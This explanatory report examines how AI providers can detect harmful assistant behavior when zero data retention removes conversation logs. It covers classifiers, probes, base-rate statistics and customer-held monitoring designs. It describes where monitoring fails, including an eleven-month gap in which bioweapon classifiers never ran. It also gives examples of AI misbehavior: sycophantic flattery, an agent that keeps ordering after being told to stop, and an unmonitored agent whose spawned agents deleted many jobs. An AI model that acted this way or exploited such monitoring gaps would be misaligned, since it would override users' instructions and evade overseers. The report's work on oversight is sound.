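# Detecting harmful AI assistant behavior when no conversation logs are kept

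## What zero retention removes and what stays visible

Companies that run AI assistants (providers) ordinarily store users' prompts and the model's replies for some weeks so that staff can review them if something goes wrong. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider commits to not storing prompts and replies once it has processed a request, subject to stated exceptions. Banks, hospitals and law firms are typical ZDR customers because their prompts contain a lot of other people's confidential information.

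Providers usually discover that an assistant has given dangerous advice or done something nobody asked it to do by reading conversations, and zero data retention (ZDR) leaves them little or nothing to read. They have other ways to learn of such failures, and so do deployers, the organisations that offer an assistant built on a provider's model to their own staff or customers. How well those ways work depends on what the provider deletes, which varies between contracts despite the name "zero retention".

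### What the providers promise

OpenAI stores two kinds of data for customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. The first is abuse-monitoring logs, which help the company enforce its usage rules and can contain prompts, replies and the outputs of classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a small model, that reads an exchange (one prompt and the reply to it) and assigns it a label such as "harmful medical advice". By default OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. The second kind is application state, the data a feature must store to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation that the user can resume. Some of it stays until the customer deletes it.

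Customers who want less storage need OpenAI's approval, and the arrangements differ in which kind of data they touch.

| Arrangement | Prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs | Application state |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Kept up to 30 days | Depends on the feature |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Left out | Depends on the feature |
| Zero Data Retention | Left out | Storage switched off for the main text requests; features that need storage may still store |
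| Safety Retention | Kept only where classifiers flag a possible violation; staff may read them | No further change |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR remove the same text from the same logs. Under ZDR, OpenAI also ignores any instruction to store a reply, but ZDR does not cover saved conversations, uploaded files or hosted agents. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's ZDR for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

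One exception to zero retention applies regardless of the customer's agreement. OpenAI scans images and files when they arrive, and if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for a person to review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to report such material.

Anthropic makes a similar promise with a wider exception. Under the "Legacy ZDR" arrangement described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store prompts or replies at rest after returning the response. But if its automated safety systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifier results under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. For ordinary commercial customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's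 data?* sets a seven-year limit on keeping the scores of flagged chats.

When a classifier flags an exchange, Anthropic can keep the transcript, and someone may later read it. Under its ordinary ZDR terms, OpenAI keeps the flag but not the text. If an exchange goes wrong in a way no classifier looks for, neither company keeps it.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud, offers an arrangement called modified abuse monitoring. For customers it approves, Microsoft doesn't store prompts and replies for abuse review or have staff read them, although automated review may continue at the moment of the request. Customers can check in their account settings that logging is off. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, a drawback that companies selling such arrangements rarely admit.

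The French provider Mistral offers zero data retention (ZDR) only for stateless requests, which need no stored history to work. Mistral's *Zero data retention* excludes agents, saved conversations, uploaded files and the company's chat product. Mistral seems to give up more oversight than its competitors on the requests it does cover, because its terms, as quoted by the policy comparison site ConductAtlas, exempt API customers with ZDR from abuse monitoring.

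Google uses the term "zero data retention" (ZDR) most loosely. For one class of frontier model, Google Cloud may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, yet it calls this logging "ZDR-aligned" for customers with a negotiated master agreement. Google's reasons are that the logs stay in the customer's own environment and that its staff have no right to review them. A customer who wants nothing stored must change the default settings and avoid connecting the model to Google Search. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the defaults can keep data computed from a prompt in durable storage for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and the Search connection comes with a three-day log of queries that customers cannot switch off.

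A deployer that has "zero retention" needs to know which product it covers. Members of the public using a chat app generally do not have it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models unless a customer has a special arrangement. Agents, which have the most room to go wrong because they take actions over many steps, often run on services that must store their history. Anthropic keeps the transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. A deployer that builds its own agent on stateless requests has to store that history itself, at least while the task lasts.

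### What survives the deletion

Take away the text and four sorts of information remain.

- Metadata, meaning facts about an exchange other than its text: the time, the length, the account, the error code. OpenAI counts metadata and usage statistics as "system data", separate from customer content.
- Classifier labels, where the provider keeps them. A label might record that an exchange at 14:02 scored high for self-harm, without a word of what either side wrote.
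- Billing counts. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word, so they have to know how much text went in and came out.
- Whatever the deployer stores. ZDR binds the provider, and a deployer that passes every prompt through its own servers can keep all of them if its promises to its users allow it.

Records kept by the customer are easily overlooked. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which is hard to do without some records. Customers can keep these records with existing tools. Google offers a setting that writes requests and responses to a database table the customer chooses, and several of Anthropic's agent tools run on the customer's side, so screenshots, files and the agent's long-term notes stay there.

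Metadata can suggest that a service has changed, for example through a jump in error codes, a sudden halving of reply length, or many users leaving after one answer. But it mostly doesn't show whether the content of a reply was right or wrong. A reply recommending 5 milligrams of a drug and a reply recommending 50 have almost the same length, cost the same and finish in the same time. A failure like this appears in the metadata only if it changes how people or machines behave afterwards.

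### Where the assistant runs

All of this assumes a cloud service that reads each request, answers it and deletes it. The provider's computers hold the text in readable form for a few seconds or minutes, during which the provider can run any check it likes. The protection depends on the provider keeping its promise to delete the text afterwards.

A cloud service can also be built so that its operator cannot read the data it handles. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing a partial version of this, in which content is stored on OpenAI's machines but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. These keys protect stored text, but the model still needs readable text while it computes a reply. Protecting the text at that stage requires a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its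 contents. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, then shows an outsider which software is running there. Any safety check also has to run inside the protected area, and the designers have to decide beforehand what it may report outside it.

Finally, the whole model can run on the user's phone or laptop. The provider then receives no requests, so it has no billing counts, labels or metadata unless the device sends them. A program installed on a laptop may still rely on a cloud model. Mistral's command-line assistant, for example, runs on the user's machine but calls a model in the cloud for every answer, so the ordinary cloud rules apply to those calls.

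### Misbehavior and misuse

Misuse is harmful conduct by a user who uses the assistant as a tool, for example to write a convincing fraud email. Misbehavior is harmful conduct by the assistant, whether or not the user wanted it. Both can occur together, as when a user asks for something dangerous and the model complies. The cases that matter most here involve misbehavior without misuse, where a blameless user asks a reasonable question and the assistant does harm.

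Most of what providers have published about monitoring concerns misuse. Microsoft's abuse monitoring scores a customer by how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, and gives extra weight to signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). Google Cloud investigates whether a customer has violated its policies. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies longer retention for the company's strongest models by saying that some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, credits OpenAI with regular reports on disrupting malicious uses of its systems.

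Two company posts suggest a wider view that includes misbehavior by the model as well as misuse by people. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement about monitoring data that customers hold themselves, names "both misuse and autonomous misbehavior" as dangers of more capable models. But the signals it lists, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, are about people. OpenAI's August post comes closer to addressing the model's own behavior, with the example of a system that continues to act after being told to stop.

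Systems built to catch misuse by customers are only partly suited to catching misbehavior by the model. Classifiers can check replies as well as prompts, and Microsoft's do. But a classifier trained to recognise weapons recipes is unlikely to flag a polite reply that gives a dose of a child's painkiller ten times too large. Suspending an account makes sense if the customer is running a fraud, but it doesn't fix a fault in the model, which would still affect every other customer.

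### One deployment and four failures

To compare methods on equal terms, suppose a national pharmacy chain offers customers an assistant that answers questions about medicines and can also act as an agent, reordering prescriptions and changing appointments. It runs on a provider's cloud model under ZDR, and the chain keeps no transcripts either. The assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, one per user. Four things go wrong.

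In Failure A, the assistant gives a wrong medical dose in 1 of every 10,000 exchanges, or to 100 people a day. A pharmacist who read any of these exchanges would easily spot the mistake, but the customer probably would not.

In Failure B, the assistant starts flattering its users after an update. It agrees with their theories about their symptoms and praises their decisions to stop treatment. The change affects a large share of replies, but few of them would look alarming on their own. Users like the flattery, so the figures still collected (visit length, return visits and ratings) will, if anything, improve.

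In failure C, the agent keeps acting after a customer has told it to stop. Here one customer's task produces a series of requests to the model, so the rule of one exchange per user does not apply. The software trims old messages as the task goes on, and no single request contains both the instruction to stop and the orders placed afterwards. Each step looks routine, so someone has to view the steps in sequence to notice the fault, although the chain's order system will still have a record of the unwanted medicines.

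Failure D is one that nobody has thought of, so it has no classifier, test or category on a complaint form, and no example can be given. The set includes it because many of the harms AI might cause "cannot be reliably anticipated" before a model is available for use, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observes.

### Why rare failures are hard to count

A classifier's usefulness against a failure like A depends on three numbers. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. The base rate is how common the harm is, here 1 in 10,000.

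Give the pharmacy's provider a good classifier for wrong doses, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. (These figures are invented for the example.) Of the day's 100 dangerous replies it flags 90. Of the 999,900 harmless ones it flags 9,999. Only about 1 flag in 112 is therefore correct, even though the classifier is right about 99% of all exchanges. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p, the share of flags that are correct is

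r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is tiny, false positives far outnumber correct flags. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the share of flags that are correct to about 1 in 12. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in roughly 11,000 harmless exchanges.

With ordinary logs, people can work around this problem. A pharmacist could read 500 of the day's flagged exchanges, expect to find four or five real errors, and learn from them what had gone wrong. If ZDR has removed the text, the provider knows there were 10,089 flags but can't tell which 90 are real. It can still track the daily total. Suppose an update doubles the number of wrong doses. The total rises by about 89 a day, but chance alone typically shifts it by about 100 up or down, so the provider can't detect the increase from one day's total. Over 30 days the excess grows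 to about 2,700 flags against chance variation of about 550, which is enough to notice. But if the false-positive rate drifted from 1% to 1.01%, perhaps because flu season had changed what customers ask about, that would add 100 flags a day, and the totals would look the same.

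## Checking each exchange before it is deleted

Even under zero data retention, a provider's server holds a request in memory while answering it, and a classifier can read the text during that time. If a parent asks the pharmacy chain's assistant how much paracetamol syrup to give a four-year-old, the check might run as follows.

1. The server decrypts the request into memory. A first classifier can read the prompt now, before the model has written anything.
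2. The model writes its reply one token at a time, and a second classifier reads the reply together with the prompt.
3. The classifier produces a score between 0 and 1 for each label it has, such as "wrong dose". If the score stays below a threshold that the provider has chosen, the reply goes to the parent.
4. If the score passes the threshold, the software either withholds the reply or sends it anyway and records a flag.
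5. The server discards the text. It keeps at most a short record (label, score, time, model version) and adds one to the day's total.

The provider has to decide whether to hold the reply back until the classifier has read all of it. Holding it back makes the customer wait, so many chat services prefer to show the reply as the model writes it and cut it off if the classifier's score rises. That works tolerably for long instructions for making a weapon, but badly for a wrong dose of a child's medicine, because the parent may have read the number before the classifier reacts.

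A check also has to finish before the text is deleted, and some services allow more time than others. In OpenAI's background mode, where a customer's software submits a long job and collects the result later, the reply stays on disk for roughly ten minutes. Deployers can also run their own checks. OpenAI has a separate moderation service that labels text and stores nothing, so the pharmacy chain could send every exchange through it and keep only the labels. However, its categories cover matters such as violence and self-harm, not wrong doses.

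Blocking harmful replies protects people even if nobody learns anything from it. In failure A, a classifier with 90% recall would stop 90 of the day's 100 wrong doses. It would also block some harmless replies, and the affected customers would have to ask a pharmacist. Measuring how often the assistant fails, and whether it is getting worse, is harder without the text.

### Guard models and probes

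The classifier is often a guard model, a separate language model that reads the exchange and outputs a label. A provider can use a guard model with any assistant, but every exchange then passes through two models.

A cheaper design uses the assistant's own internal activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A small program called a probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

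score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The assistant has already computed h to answer, so the probe adds very little computation. But only the company running the model can see the activations, so a deployer like the pharmacy chain can't use probes. The provider also has to train a new probe for each new model.

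The best-known published figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed guard models around Anthropic's Claude to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical and biological weapons. A language model generated the guard models' training text from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The guard models reduced the success rate of a set of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to answer by 23.7%.

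Both the computation needed and the refusal rate have since fallen substantially. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a lightweight classifier to screen all traffic and sent only the suspicious exchanges to one that needed more computation. Their system used about a fortieth as much computation as a guard model that read every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes identified high-stakes conversations about as accurately as medium-sized guard models, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

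So cost is no longer much of a reason to leave traffic unchecked. It is less clear how accurate the checks would be for the pharmacy. Because nearly all production traffic is harmless, the refusal rate is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate, and rates of 0.05% to 0.38% are low. But a classifier can recognize a request for a nerve agent by its topic, while to catch a wrong dose it has to know the correct one for that drug, age and weight. A simple program that extracted the drug and dose and checked them against a pharmacist's reference table might catch wrong doses better than either design.

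### Counting wrong doses that nobody can reread

Suppose the provider lowers its false-positive rate for wrong doses to 0.1% and keeps recall at 90%. Each day the classifier flags 90 of the 100 dangerous replies and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, and nobody can find out which ones after the text is deleted.

The provider can still estimate how many wrong doses there were. Call the flagged share of all exchanges q. It consists of the harmful exchanges that the classifier caught and the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, so with recall r, false-positive rate f and true failure rate p,

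q = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With the pharmacy's numbers, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or almost exactly 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. The estimate doesn't identify any individual exchange.

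The estimate is also fragile, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the provider believes the false-positive rate is 0.10% but it is really 0.11%, the formula gives 2.1 wrong doses per 10,000, about twice the true rate. If the false-positive rate is really 0.09%, the formula gives a negative number of wrong doses. An error in recall affects the estimate much less. If recall is really 80% instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate is 0.9 per 10,000.

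The lower false-positive rate makes a change easier to notice. At 1%, a doubling of wrong doses could not be distinguished from chance variation in any single day's total. At 0.1%, the standard deviation of the daily total is only about 33 (roughly the square root of 1,090), so the 90 extra flags are a rise of 2.7 standard deviations, which chance produces on about one ordinary day in 300. However long the provider waited, though, it still couldn't tell a doubling from drift, because a false-positive rate that moved from 0.10% to 0.11% would add about 100 flags a day.

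A second check on the flagged exchanges would help a good deal. Some evidence of how well such a check performs comes from the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's use of its models, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes in an appendix. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the system's second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also threw out most of the true positives.

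That trade may be a good one for counting. If a second stage did the same for the pharmacy and kept half of the real flags, about 45 real flags and 5 false ones would remain each day. A doubling of wrong doses would then add 45 flags to a daily total that varies by about 7 by chance, while a tenth more false positives would add less than one. But the pharmacy's second stage would have to finish before the server deleted the text, whereas Anthropic's works on stored records. The lost flags could also bias the count. As thezvi points out, losing true positives is tolerable if the loss is random but a real problem if it follows a pattern. For example, if the second stage always dismissed errors in children's doses, the count would look clean but omit the worst cases.

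### Measuring the classifier without users' text

The correction requires the classifier's recall and false-positive rate. A provider can't measure these on deleted text, so it has to calibrate the classifier on text it may keep. Testers can write labelled conversations, some with correct doses and some with wrong ones, and feed them to the classifier among the real traffic, marked so that the software leaves them out of the day's total. The provider can also use public collections of conversations, or conversations that people have agreed to share.

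A pharmacist who prepares 1,000 replies with wrong doses can measure recall to within about one percentage point. The estimate depends mostly on the false-positive rate, which takes far more test exchanges to measure. Among 10,000 harmless test exchanges, the classifier would flag about 10 by mistake, give or take 3. That uncertainty alone shifts the estimated failure rate by about 3.5 per 10,000, when the true rate is 1 per 10,000. To detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% with reasonable confidence, the provider needs about 400,000 harmless exchanges.

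No pharmacist will check 400,000 replies by hand. A language model could write them, but if it got one dose in 10,000 wrong, as the assistant does, the set would include 40 dangerous replies labeled "harmless". The classifier would correctly flag about 36 of them, and the provider would count those as false positives. This would raise the measured false positive rate by 0.009 percentage points, nearly as much as the drift the exercise was meant to detect.

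Test text may also differ from what customers type, which can include misspellings and half-explained symptoms. The evidence on whether this makes probes less accurate is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic text and found that they still worked well on real conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing kinds of probe performed poorly when inputs were much longer than those in training. If a pharmacy's customers started pasting in whole discharge letters, the added length alone might change the probe's false-positive rate. Conversations from consenting users would be more realistic, but people who agree to share their medical questions may ask different questions from people who refuse.

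Some of the drift comes from changes the provider makes. After launching a model called Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier using a revised written account of what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the classifier now flags many fewer benign requests. This helps users, but flag totals from before and after the change are not comparable. Anthropic says in its *Voluntary commitments* that it regularly updates its classifiers and other detection methods based on how people use its models.

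A provider can handle its own classifier updates fairly well. For a week, it can run the old and new classifiers on the same live exchanges, in memory, and count the exchanges that both flag and those that only one flags. Rerunning a fixed set of test conversations daily will also reveal any change in the classifier, but not a change in what customers ask.

Random assignment is the better tool for that. Suppose the provider gives an updated assistant to a randomly chosen half of the pharmacy's customers. Flu season affects both halves equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the update doubles wrong doses, the updated half produces about 590 flags a day and the other half about 545. Chance variation in that difference is about 34, so one day of data isn't enough, but after ten days the difference is 450 against chance variation of about 107. If the update also changed how the assistant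 writes, the classifier might make more mistakes on the new style. To rule that out, the provider would need checked samples of the new model's harmless replies.

### Failures that a label misses

Counts without text work much better for failure B, the flattery, because it is common. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of replies flatter the customer before the update and 30% after it, and that the provider's flattery classifier is mediocre, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Daily flags would jump from 115,000 to 245,000, too large a change for chance or any plausible drift to explain. The correction would also recover the 30% rate. The provider would not want to block so many replies, but it would know that the update had changed something and could withdraw it. This requires the provider to have already built a flattery classifier and defined flattery well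 enough to distinguish it from ordinary kindness to a worried person.

The agent in failure C gets past the check for a different reason, because the classifier reads one request at a time and the fault shows only across several. Better recall wouldn't help. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. The company has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Catching failure C likewise requires linking requests, which means keeping some information from one request to the next.

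Failure D has no label of its own, so an obvious remedy is to add a catch-all label. thezvi lists what Anthropic's internal monitors check for, including deception, sabotage of the task and attempts to avoid observation, and suggests adding anything the monitor can't interpret. This is a good idea when transcripts are stored, because a person can read the strange cases, and some turn out to be new kinds of failure.

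The catch-all is much less useful under zero retention. The pharmacy's provider might learn that "strange" exchanges had risen from 400 a day to 700, but it couldn't tell whether the assistant had begun to do something harmful or a television program had prompted people to ask odd questions. The rise would be a reason to start testing, but would give little indication of what to test for. The count would also exclude any failure that looked normal to the classifier, as a wrong dose does to most people.

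### Eleven months without a check

A low count of flags can also mean that the classifier wasn't running. Anthropic disclosed a large example of this in August 2026.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026 those classifiers checked none of the conversations on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the replies. The fullest account, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

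The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. According to the report, as quoted by The Next Web, such traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone checking the flags from the feedback platforms would have found none, as they also would have if the year had been entirely harmless and the classifiers had made no mistakes.

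Anthropic could find out afterwards what it had missed because it still had the transcripts. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag harmful biological content in every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack a model to test it, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate ends.

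If the same gap had opened in a ZDR service, no such review would have been possible, because the provider would have known how many exchanges went unchecked but not what they contained. Even with the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. thezvi thinks the company is right to worry most about undiscovered gaps of the same sort, and adds that getting around the classifiers may often mean finding a route on which they don't run.

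Partial coverage can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's internal monitoring covers every exchange in some categories and only a sample in others. According to ai.rud.is, the sampling rate for one broad class of internal traffic is 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor would check 2,000 of the pharmacy's exchanges a day and encounter a wrong dose about once every five days. Some agents were not monitored at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

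Gaps like these are among the few problems a provider can find without any text, if it counts checks as well as flags. The pharmacy's provider bills for 1,000,000 exchanges a day, so the classifier's daily count should also be 1,000,000. If the count is 880,000, 120,000 exchanges went unchecked. Testers can also send a known wrong dose through every route into the service (the app, the website and the telephone line) and see whether it is flagged each time.

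A classifier that wrongly flags only 1 harmless exchange in 10,000 should produce about 13,000 false flags in 133 million exchanges, so a total of zero is strong evidence that it isn't running. The provider has to count flags separately for each route to see that zero. If a route loses its classifier, the combined total dips and someone might notice, but the feedback platforms had run without classifiers from the start, so they caused no dip.

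## Finding patterns across exchanges when the customer holds the records

A pharmacy agent might keep ordering medicines after a customer has told it to stop. A monitor can catch this only by connecting the instruction with the later orders, but by then the server has deleted the instruction. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both decided that their most capable models needed monitoring across exchanges, and both eventually proposed that their customers hold the records.

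### Does detection need a stored record?

Some harms show only across several exchanges. To detect them, a system has to keep some information about the earlier exchanges. That information is a stored record, which someone has to hold even under zero retention.

The clearest examples of harms that show only across exchanges are cases of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version gets past the model's restrictions. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

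Fewer harms are like this than one might think, though. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the deployer's software usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. A classifier that reads the tenth request therefore reads the first nine messages too. It misses a pattern only if the pattern spans separate conversations or accounts, or if the software drops old messages to save space, as the pharmacy's agent does. The chain could close part of that gap by having its software copy any instruction to stop into every later request, so that a classifier could read the instruction and the forbidden order together. This would help only with instructions that somebody thought to preserve.

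Detecting behavior over time requires keeping some information over time, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article. However, very little information can be enough. A daily total of flattery flags reduces a million exchanges to one number, and it is enough to show that an update has made the assistant more flattering. The information can also be kept outside the AI service, as in the pharmacy's order system, which stores every order for the pharmacy's own purposes.

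The record doesn't have to be text to detect failure C. While each request is in memory, the provider's software could check whether the customer asked the agent to stop and whether the agent placed an order. It could store the two results with a task number and the time, and raise an alert whenever an order follows a request to stop. The record would take up a few dozen bytes and contain none of the customer's words.

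Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent handles 50,000 tasks a day. Customers tell it to stop in 500 of them, and it continues anyway in 20 of those. A classifier for stop instructions has a recall of 90% and wrongly detects a stop in 0.5% of the other tasks, for example when a customer writes "stop sending me the cherry flavor". The order signal is exact because software can detect every call the agent makes to the ordering system. The rule catches 18 of the 20 real cases, but it also produces up to about 250 false alerts, because most of the tasks with a wrongly detected stop end in an order that the customer wanted. Only about 1 alert in 15 is correct, and nobody can reread the text to identify the correct ones.

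That may not matter much for this failure, because the software can hold the order and prompt the customer to confirm it. A false alert adds one tap for the customer, and a correct one prevents an unwanted delivery.

Unlike text, derived signals must be chosen in advance, so they are of little use against failure D, the one nobody has thought of. And if the classifier misses a stop instruction, the provider cannot find it later by running a better classifier on the stored signals. Providers could store richer signals, such as a short description of each exchange, but the more a signal reveals about the text, the harder it is for the provider to claim it has kept nothing.

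The argument shows that someone has to keep some record, but not necessarily the provider, and not necessarily of whole conversations. Conversation text is still much more useful than other records when people don't yet know what they are looking for.

### The 30-day rule and its partial reversal

At first, Anthropic simply stored the text. On June 9, 2026, it designated two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as "covered models" and began to keep their prompts and replies for 30 days. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The rule affected organizations that had zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic already stored the conversations of members of the public who used its apps.

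By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. If the automated systems flag something, one of a small set of approved reviewers can read it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. The system deletes the text after 30 days unless the automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Customers can also limit retention to part of their business by turning it on in one workspace and keeping ZDR in the others.

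In its risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, Anthropic predicted that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would break privacy rules, including the EU's data protection regulation. This overstates the law, since the regulation restricts storage but does not forbid it. Retention did create practical difficulties, though, because a firm that adds another company to the list of those storing its data has to notify its own customers and revise contracts. Anthropic also says that many firms work under rules about who may see certain material, such as drug-safety reports, which a pharmacy chain would have too.

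On August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a competing design that would also look for patterns across exchanges, but without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. OpenAI agreed that its systems needed context over time, so the two companies' policies differed less than the contrast in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case material with the customer.

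Soon afterwards, on September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Under EFS, the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks.

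Anthropic kept 30-day retention as the default, although CX Today's headline says it dropped the requirement, and applied it to two further models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. In September, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use the Fable models under ZDR for a limited time, until EFS was ready for them. It restricts this to customers' "own internal business applications", though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. An assistant for the public, like the pharmacy chain's, seems to fall outside both categories. The chain would have to accept 30-day retention, wait for EFS or use a Claude model that the rule does not cover.

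Neither replacement was fully in place by the end of November. OpenAI had said in August that it would begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, and by late November OpenAI's terms listed it as an arrangement for ZDR customers. EFS was further behind. On November 26, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) still described a staged release, with broad availability as a goal for later in the autumn.

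### What happens to an exchange under each system

If the pharmacy chain used ZDR with Private Safety Processing, an exchange would go through roughly these steps.

1. The existing classifiers check the exchange on its own, as they already do under ZDR.
2. The text goes into storage that the chain controls. Setting up this storage is a condition of the arrangement.
3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together for patterns that no single one reveals.
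4. If they find one, the chain receives the full alert. OpenAI receives its category and severity, without the text.
5. OpenAI decides from that signal whether to act against the account. The chain investigates in its own records and can choose to show OpenAI some of the text.

OpenAI has a second version that customers may not have chosen. For particular models, and after written notice, it can move a customer from ZDR to "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing". OpenAI then stores the text in encrypted logs on its own machines, and its staff may read it only if the law requires them to. OpenAI says that, for automated review, its systems may retain content that a classifier has flagged and a sample of requests.

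EFS divides the work in a similar way. The customer keeps its traffic in its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that traffic, with old exchanges dropping out as new ones arrive, and send flags directly to the customer. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company described as "on EFS" may have chosen only some of them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

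| | ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Storage the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account, if it takes that option |
| Who runs the detection | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who receives an alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who investigates | The customer, which may share text with OpenAI | The customer |
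| Position in late November 2026 | Listed in OpenAI's terms for ZDR customers | Release in stages, not yet broadly available |

OpenAI's announcement says that the company receives a category and severity, while Anthropic's says that flags go to the customer and mentions no equivalent signal to Anthropic. If Anthropic receives nothing, it can't notice when the same fault appears at forty customers in one week.

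Separate stores also make some patterns harder to find. Anthropic justifies longer storage by the need to correlate activity "across time and accounts". If an attacker uses keys stolen from three companies, each company's store holds only part of the evidence. Similarly, if a model fault appears twice a month at each of several hundred small deployers, each store holds only a few of the cases. A provider that gathers categories centrally could notice both patterns if the categories are narrow enough to be informative.

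Neither announcement gives the length of the window, and that length matters when an agent acts on a schedule. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's agent to cancel a repeat prescription that comes every 90 days, and the agent reorders it anyway. With a 30-day window, the instruction has been gone for two months when the unwanted order arrives.

### How software can read text that its operator cannot

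Both designs let a provider's software read text that the provider's staff cannot. Encryption alone is not enough, because software has to decrypt text before analyzing it.

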